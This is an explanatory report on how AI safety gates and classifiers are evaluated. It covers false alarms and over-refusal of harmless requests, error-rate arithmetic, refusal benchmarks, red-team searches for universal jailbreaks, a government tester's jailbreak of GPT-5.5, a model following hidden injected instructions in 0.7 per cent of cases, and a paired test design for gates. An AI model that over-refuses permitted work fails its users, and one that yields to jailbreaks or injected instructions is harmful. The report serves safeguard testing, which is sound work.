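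AI researchers face a gate, but Anthropic offers them no verification programme. Many would be easy to identify from their employers and publications, but deciding what else to verify would be harder. A security tester only has to show that the work is defensive. A research group might have to show that its future models will be safe, or that it doesn't intend to compete with Anthropic, and to do that it would have to reveal its plans to a rival.

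An independent body could do the vetting instead and tell Anthropic only whether the group had passed. The life-science programme is a partial precedent, because Anthropic runs it with the US government. A scheme for AI research could start with easier cases, such as safety researchers and university groups with small computing budgets. It would be less help to a start-up with large ambitions and no track record, which might be harmless but would look much like the developers Anthropic is worried about.

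Financial firms would be the easiest to verify, because regulators already license many of them and keep public registers. But a firm's licence doesn't identify the person or agent making a request. A thief using an employee's stolen account would be treated as verified, and so would a firm's own agent that had misread an invoice. If a developer introduced a gate for payments, exempting licensed banks would remove it from the firms that move the most money.

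A bank's own monitoring might be a better basis for trust than its licence. Bridgewater and Stripe are trying Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a monitoring feature that keeps the records in the customer's own cloud storage and, by default, leaves any human review to the customer's staff. Anthropic developed it with more than 100 customers, including financial companies. It could suit a bank that refuses to leave its data with a supplier, but it is unclear whether Anthropic would accept it in place of the data retention that the cyber programme has required. The bank's reviewers would also have information that a classifier lacks, such as whether the employee who asked for an exploit works in the security team.

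## How the reliability of a gate is tested

Before a bank chooses between its own reviewers and a developer's classifier, it needs to know how often each is wrong. Developers publish many test results, but most cover one layer of the safeguards rather than the whole gate. No published test appears to measure whether connecting a model to a database or a payment service changes what the gate does.

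### Three error rates

A gate's detection rate is the share of harmful requests it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless requests it flags. Its precision is the share of its flags that are correct. Precision depends on how common harmful requests are, so the same gate will usually have lower precision among a bank's own staff than among anonymous users.

#### Example 1: most flags can be wrong

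Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, and a gate has a detection rate of 95 per cent and a false positive rate of 1 per cent. A million requests would divide up like this:

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 flags are correct, a precision of about 0.9 per cent. Catching all 100 harmful requests would raise precision to only 1 per cent, whereas cutting the false positive rate to 0.1 per cent would raise it to 8.7 per cent.

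A single flag from such a gate is weak evidence against the user, which is a good reason to downgrade the model or look more closely before closing anyone's account.

The same arithmetic gives a rough check on published figures. Anthropic's weapons filter on Sonnet 4.5 flagged 0.05 per cent of real traffic in its month-long trial. If 1 request in 10,000 was harmful, at most a fifth of those flags were correct. Nobody outside Anthropic knows the share of harmful requests, so the precision could be much higher or lower.

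#### Example 2: small error rates add up

Suppose a gate wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless requests, and a session with a coding assistant involves 50 of them. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

1 − 0.999^50 ≈ 4.9 per cent

For a database migration that takes 500 requests, the chance is about 39 per cent.

In practice the errors are often linked, because text that triggers the gate once usually stays in the conversation. Linked errors affect fewer sessions, but repeatedly. In the extreme case, 0.1 per cent of sessions would trigger the gate on all 50 requests and the rest would never trigger it. The error rate per request would be the same as before, but a few users would find the model unusable, much as Famulare did when "hello" triggered the gate in session after session.

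#### Example 3: a perfect score leaves room for misses

Suppose a developer tests a gate with 300 harmful requests and it catches them all. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^300, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 1 per cent. So at 95 per cent confidence, the gate could still be missing up to 1 harmful request in 100. When there are no misses, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests. To support a claim that the gate misses no more than 1 request in 1,000, the developer would need about 3,000 tests without a miss.

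The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and resemble the requests the gate will receive. Three hundred rewordings of ten requests provide little more evidence than ten tests. Attackers' requests also aren't a random sample, because someone who finds a gap will keep using it. The average miss rate is then a poor guide to how often that person will succeed. Testers therefore also look for universal jailbreaks, techniques that get past the safeguards on many different harmful requests without being redesigned for each one.

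### Results on fixed sets of requests

The simplest test is for the developer to give each new model the same set of requests. On one set of disguised requests for help with cyberattacks, OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 88.4 to 94.4) and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent (53.9 to 64.1). The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The set of test requests favours the newer model, Astra. OpenAI had other AI models write the requests to get past its GPT models, and it warns that the older models' low scores don't reflect their performance on real traffic. Some of these attacking models also supplied training data for Astra. To check that Astra hadn't simply learned the patterns in their requests, OpenAI took half the test requests from an attacking model that it had kept out of Astra's training.

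#### Why a model's refusal rate is not the gate's detection rate

OpenAI tested the model without the classifiers used in production, and it acknowledges that the result measures only one layer. Even if a gate missed all of these requests, Astra would still refuse 91.5 per cent of them.

Adding the missing layer could change the result a lot or hardly at all, depending on whether it misses the same requests as the model. Out of 1,000 disguised requests, about 85 would get past Astra's own training. If a classifier catches 900 of the 1,000 and its misses are unrelated to the model's, only eight or nine of the 85 would get past both layers. But if the same disguises work against both, all 85 could be among the 100 requests that the classifier misses. For biology, OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from its classifiers so that the two are less likely to fail together.

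The two measures gave very different results for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model alone refused only 5.8 per cent of a similar set of disguised requests about high-risk biology. But an outside organisation that attacked Sol with its safeguards running found no universal jailbreak in any subject it tested. The two tests used different attacks, so they are only loosely comparable, but judging the product by the refusal rate alone would have been badly misleading.

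Refusal rates on harmful requests don't measure false alarms. SecureBio, an outside organisation that tests models for biological risks, ran one of the few published tests that measure both kinds of error with safeguards switched on. Astra refused 82.9 per cent of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2 per cent for Sol, but it also refused 4.7 per cent of the harmless ones, compared with 1 per cent for Sol. The score counts both full blocks and answers that a panel of AI models judged to be of no real help, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the classifiers.

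#### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic tests a model working in Claude Code on 61 prohibited cyber requests, such as writing malware, and 61 sensitive but permitted ones, such as testing a website for weaknesses. It runs each request ten times, without the extra safeguards in its products.

| Model | Test | Product safeguards | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Disguised cyber requests | Off | 91.5% |
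| GPT-5.6 Sol | Disguised cyber requests | Off | 59.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | SecureBio's biology requests | On | 82.9% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic's cyber requests | Off | 88.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic's cyber requests | Off | 85.2% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic's cyber requests | Off | 84.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic's cyber requests | Off | 81.0% |

Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's small, fast model, also helped with 98.9 per cent of the permitted requests. It did better on both measures than its predecessor, Haiku 4.5, which refused 66.6 per cent of the prohibited requests and helped with 88.7 per cent of the permitted ones.

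Readers can't use the table to rank the two companies' models against each other, because OpenAI built its requests to defeat refusals and Anthropic doesn't describe its own that way. The ranking among the Claude models is also uncertain. With 61 requests, each one is worth 1.6 percentage points, and the ten runs of each request are not independent tests. The gap between Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 amounts to fewer than three requests.

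These results help explain why Anthropic adds a gate. Opus 5.5 complied with almost a fifth of the prohibited requests when its training was the only safeguard.

#### Google's figures

Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon covers the same topics, with sections on how well the safeguards cover cyber and weapons requests, how well they resist attack, and what external testers did. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presented the company's approach to a general audience when Google made the model widely available in October.

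The results that have circulated are mostly qualitative. The Italian technology site Punto Informatico reports in *Gemini 4 Argon: protezioni contro usi illeciti del modello* that Argon blocks more requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons than earlier models. The only percentage it gives is for a different problem. Argon followed instructions hidden in web pages, code or emails in 0.7 per cent of cases. The blogger thezvi quotes Google's statement that attack testing "satisfied required launch thresholds", which is hard to interpret without knowing the thresholds. He complains that he often couldn't tell what the scores in the longer safety report meant.

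No figure for Argon is therefore closely comparable to OpenAI's 91.5 per cent or Anthropic's 81 to 88.5 per cent, but this does not mean Argon's safeguards are weaker.

### Attacks that adapt

Testing with a fixed set of known attacks shows whether safeguards still stop them. Finding new weaknesses requires people or software that adjust their attacks after each refusal.

OpenAI tests a model with an automated attacker that converses with it and changes its approach after each answer. The attacker gets a set number of attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no harmful help in any of them. A model with a 99 per cent chance of resisting each attempt, independently of the others, would pass a test of 100 attempts only 37 per cent of the time. Astra did better than earlier models against attackers that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training.

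OpenAI also attacked Astra with its safeguards running. None of the cyber jailbreaks reported for earlier models led to a working exploit on the benchmark OpenAI used. A search for new techniques found some that got the model to help with exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them. One part of this work took an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on an A100 chip or equivalent, which is about 23 years on a single chip. The attackers could often read the model's reasoning and OpenAI's internal policies. Outsiders can't, so the same search would presumably take them longer.

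#### Outside testers

OpenAI also had four private firms try to break Astra's safeguards. The firms could see which stage had blocked each attempt, and OpenAI reports that they found no jailbreak that met its criteria. The criteria are based on how much forbidden help a jailbreak obtains and how much it weakens the model, so one that worked but left Astra much less capable might not have counted.

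Government testers had more success with an earlier model, GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that experts at the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak that drew out prohibited content on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied, including in long tasks with tools. OpenAI has since strengthened its classifiers, so this result can't be assumed to hold for the newer models. But it shows that a gate can pass its developer's tests and still be open to a jailbreak that works across the whole subject.

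The broadest independent comparison is *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by FAR.AI, a research nonprofit. FAR.AI broke known jailbreaks into components and wrote software that recombined them into several hundred thousand prompts. It then estimated how much an attacker using that software would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject.

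| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; probably over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; probably over $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | $58 across all subjects; $24 for cyber alone |

A price is more informative than a pass mark because it takes into account that a determined attacker will keep trying. But the figures are for an attacker with little skill, and FAR.AI found that expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold for some models. FAR.AI also held some attacks back, and it describes the ranking as a minimum standard, not a certificate of safety. The tests date from July, before Astra, Argon and the later Fable models.

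Another limitation for anyone choosing a gate is that the ranking measures only resistance to attack, so a model that refused every request would come first. FAR.AI also didn't explain in its announcement how it scored harmful requests that Fable 5 handed to Opus 4.8.

FAR.AI published its own results, which is less common than it should be. The public has seen much of the other outside work on Astra's safeguards only as a few sentences in OpenAI's system card, and OpenAI set the criteria for the four firms' work. Outside testers need the developer's cooperation to learn which layer stopped a request, so some dependence on the developer is hard to avoid. Publishing the number of attempts, the time allowed and the false alarms alongside the attack results would make the testers' findings much easier to judge.

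#### Monitoring after release

A gate handles far more requests after release than in any test, but false alarms are easier to discover than misses. People complain about false alarms, while someone who gets forbidden help is unlikely to report it. The developer therefore has to look for misses in its records or wait for reports from researchers and victims. OpenAI has a team on call around the clock to investigate new jailbreaks, and it is working with other companies on a common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks.

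How customers connect also affects what a developer can monitor. OpenAI's monitor for unauthorised actions doesn't cover Astra in the Chat Completions API, because the model can't reason and use tools at the same time there. In the Responses API, some requests carry nothing that links them into a conversation. The monitor can still raise an alert about one of these requests, but it can't follow the whole task or pause it. The retailer therefore couldn't assume that a test in ChatGPT showed how well its own software was protected.

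### How a fallback distorts a benchmark

A gate can also distort tests of the model behind it. Suppose the stronger model would solve 80 per cent of a benchmark's 100 tasks and the weaker one 50 per cent, and the gate flags 20 tasks that are as hard as the rest on average. The score then depends on how the tester treats those 20. It would be 74 per cent if the tester counts the weaker model's answers to them, and 80 per cent if the tester excludes them.

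| Treatment of flagged tasks | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 80 × 0.8 | 64% |
| Let the weaker model finish them | (80 × 0.8) + (20 × 0.5) | 74% |
| Leave them out | (80 × 0.8) ÷ 80 | 80% |

A customer who hasn't set up a fallback can expect a score of about 64 per cent, and one with automatic switching about 74 per cent. The last score, which leaves out the flagged tasks, estimates the stronger model's own ability, but only because the flagged tasks here were of average difficulty. In a cybersecurity benchmark the gate would probably flag the most serious tasks, and leaving those out could overstate or understate the model's ability.

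An unnoticed fallback does the most damage in a test of dangerous abilities. Some of the results would come from the new model's predecessor, so the tester might conclude that the new model is safer than it is.

A test that checks only whether the gate fires can miss a failure of the safeguard, because the gate may correctly flag a harmful request that the weaker model then answers. A tester has to record both whether the gate fired and whether the user received harmful help.

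#### How Inspect handles it

Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, logs which model wrote each answer, so a tester can separate the tasks that the stronger model completed alone from those where the weaker model helped. It also detects when Anthropic's server sends later requests straight to the weaker model without a new refusal.

If Inspect is set to treat refusals as errors, it stops the entire test at the first refusal by default, but another option makes it record the failed task and continue. The model that marks the answers may also have a gate, and if it refuses to read an answer about hacking, that answer could get the wrong mark. Inspect allows different settings for the marker and the model under test.

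When a fallback model answers, Anthropic's interface doesn't report which subject triggered the gate, so a tester who wants both the score and the reasons for the flags would have to run the tasks twice, once with the fallback and once without. The fallback option works only through Anthropic's API; on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms, Inspect ignores the setting and displays a warning. Automatic retries can also hide false alarms, because a request that fails once and then passes may look like an ordinary success unless the tester checks the refusal count.

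Inspect depends on the developer to report the switch, so it could not have detected the hidden limit Anthropic placed on AI research when it launched Fable 5.

### A test for a gate triggered by access

Suppose the retailer suspects that its assistant gets worse, or hands over to an older model, whenever it is connected to the customer database. It could test this by giving the assistant the same tasks with and without the connection.

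The tasks have to be possible in both cases. The retailer could paste the necessary order records into every message, so that the assistant never needs the database to find the answer. It would use a copy of the database filled with invented customers, which removes the risk to real ones. It could then run each task in five versions:

| Version | Connected system | Name of the tool | Account's permission |
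|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | None | None |
| B | An empty database | Store records | Read-only |
| C | The copy of the customer database | Store records | Read-only |
| D | The copy of the customer database | Store records | Read and write |
| E | The copy of the customer database | Disease records | Read-only |

If flags increase from A to B, adding any tool is enough to affect the gate. An increase from B to C would point to the database's contents as the cause, and an increase from C to D would point to the permission to make changes. Comparing C with E isolates the effect of the name, and could have confirmed or refuted Famulare's theory about his disease server.

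A developer's gate may detect a permission only from the tool's description. The retailer could test this by describing a tool as able to change records when its account is read-only. If the gate flags requests as though the tool could change records, it is relying on the description. If the flags match the account's real permission, the developer must have another source of information about the connected system.

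Each run should start in a new conversation, and the versions should come in random order. The developer may consider account history, so running all the versions with write access last could make them look more suspicious than they are.

#### Reading the results

Pairing the tasks makes small effects easier to find, because the retailer only needs to look at tasks where the two versions differ. Suppose that, out of 500 tasks, 12 trigger the gate only with the connection and 2 only without it. If the connection made no difference, each of those 14 tasks would be equally likely to trigger the gate only with it or only without it, and a split at least this uneven would happen about 1.3 per cent of the time. That would be fairly strong evidence that the connection matters. If no task triggers the gate in 300 connected runs, the connection could still cause a switch about once in every 100 tasks,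 as in the third example.

Detecting a silent downgrade takes more work because there are no flags to count, so the retailer would have to mark the answers and compare the scores. With about 300 separate tasks in each version, it would have roughly an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the score from 80 to 70 per cent. Even a clear fall wouldn't prove that a gate was responsible, because extra tools can distract any model. If the score drops just as much in version B, with the empty database, distraction is the likelier cause.

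The retailer should also include requests that a good gate should stop, and agree on them with the developer in advance. Otherwise it would learn only about false alarms. Testing whether the model deletes or pays for things without permission is separate, because a model can make those mistakes without triggering any gate.

#### Long tasks and updates

Tests that use only short tasks would miss problems that build up over a long job. The retailer could run jobs of 5, 50 and 500 requests and note when the gate first fires in each. If false alarms are independent and occur on 0.1 per cent of requests, the gate should flag about 0.5, 4.9 and 39 per cent of these jobs respectively. A much higher rate in the longest jobs would suggest that the accumulated conversation is making the gate more sensitive. If the rate is far lower than expected, the same few jobs may be setting it off repeatedly.

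Long tasks also matter for testing misuse detection, because a test of single requests can't reproduce a harmful project that someone has split into steps that are each permissible.

The results would go out of date quickly. OpenAI trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each model, so each new model has a new gate. A gate can also change while the model stays the same, as Fable 5's did in August when Anthropic retrained its biology classifier. An update to the coding assistant could change the tool descriptions that the gate reads. The retailer would need to repeat the test after any of these changes, using the original tasks for comparison and some new tasks in case the developer has trained on the original ones.

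#### What has been published

No developer or outside tester appears to have published the whole test, and for some parts there is no evidence at all.

| Part of the test | Closest published evidence |
|---|---|
| Same tasks with and without a connection | None found |
| Renamed tools | Famulare's bug report, without a controlled comparison |
| Read-only and write permissions | None found |
| Long tasks | OpenAI's attacks over several turns, which don't vary the connection |
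| Repeats after updates | OpenAI's checks that old jailbreaks still fail |

OpenAI has published a different kind of paired test, which varies the user's status. It gave Astra the same security tasks with ordinary access and with Daybreak Blue, its configuration for vetted defenders. On tasks that called for a demonstration exploit, Astra completed 2.4 per cent with ordinary access and 92 per cent with Daybreak Blue. On simulated attacks of the sort security teams carry out with permission, the figure rose from 7.4 to 76.9 per cent. Because the differences are so large, most of the failures under ordinary access were almost certainly due to the restrictions rather than a lack of ability.

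The same method would work for a connection. A developer could apply it more easily than the retailer because the developer can read the gate's scores directly, and could see that a connected database had pushed a harmless request closer to the threshold even if the gate hadn't flagged it.

OpenAI's planning for Astra's safeguards includes a catastrophic misuse scenario in which a major intrusion into international financial systems causes losses in the billions of dollars. A bank's own agent, connected to a payment service with the bank's permission, would be a different test from this kind of attack.
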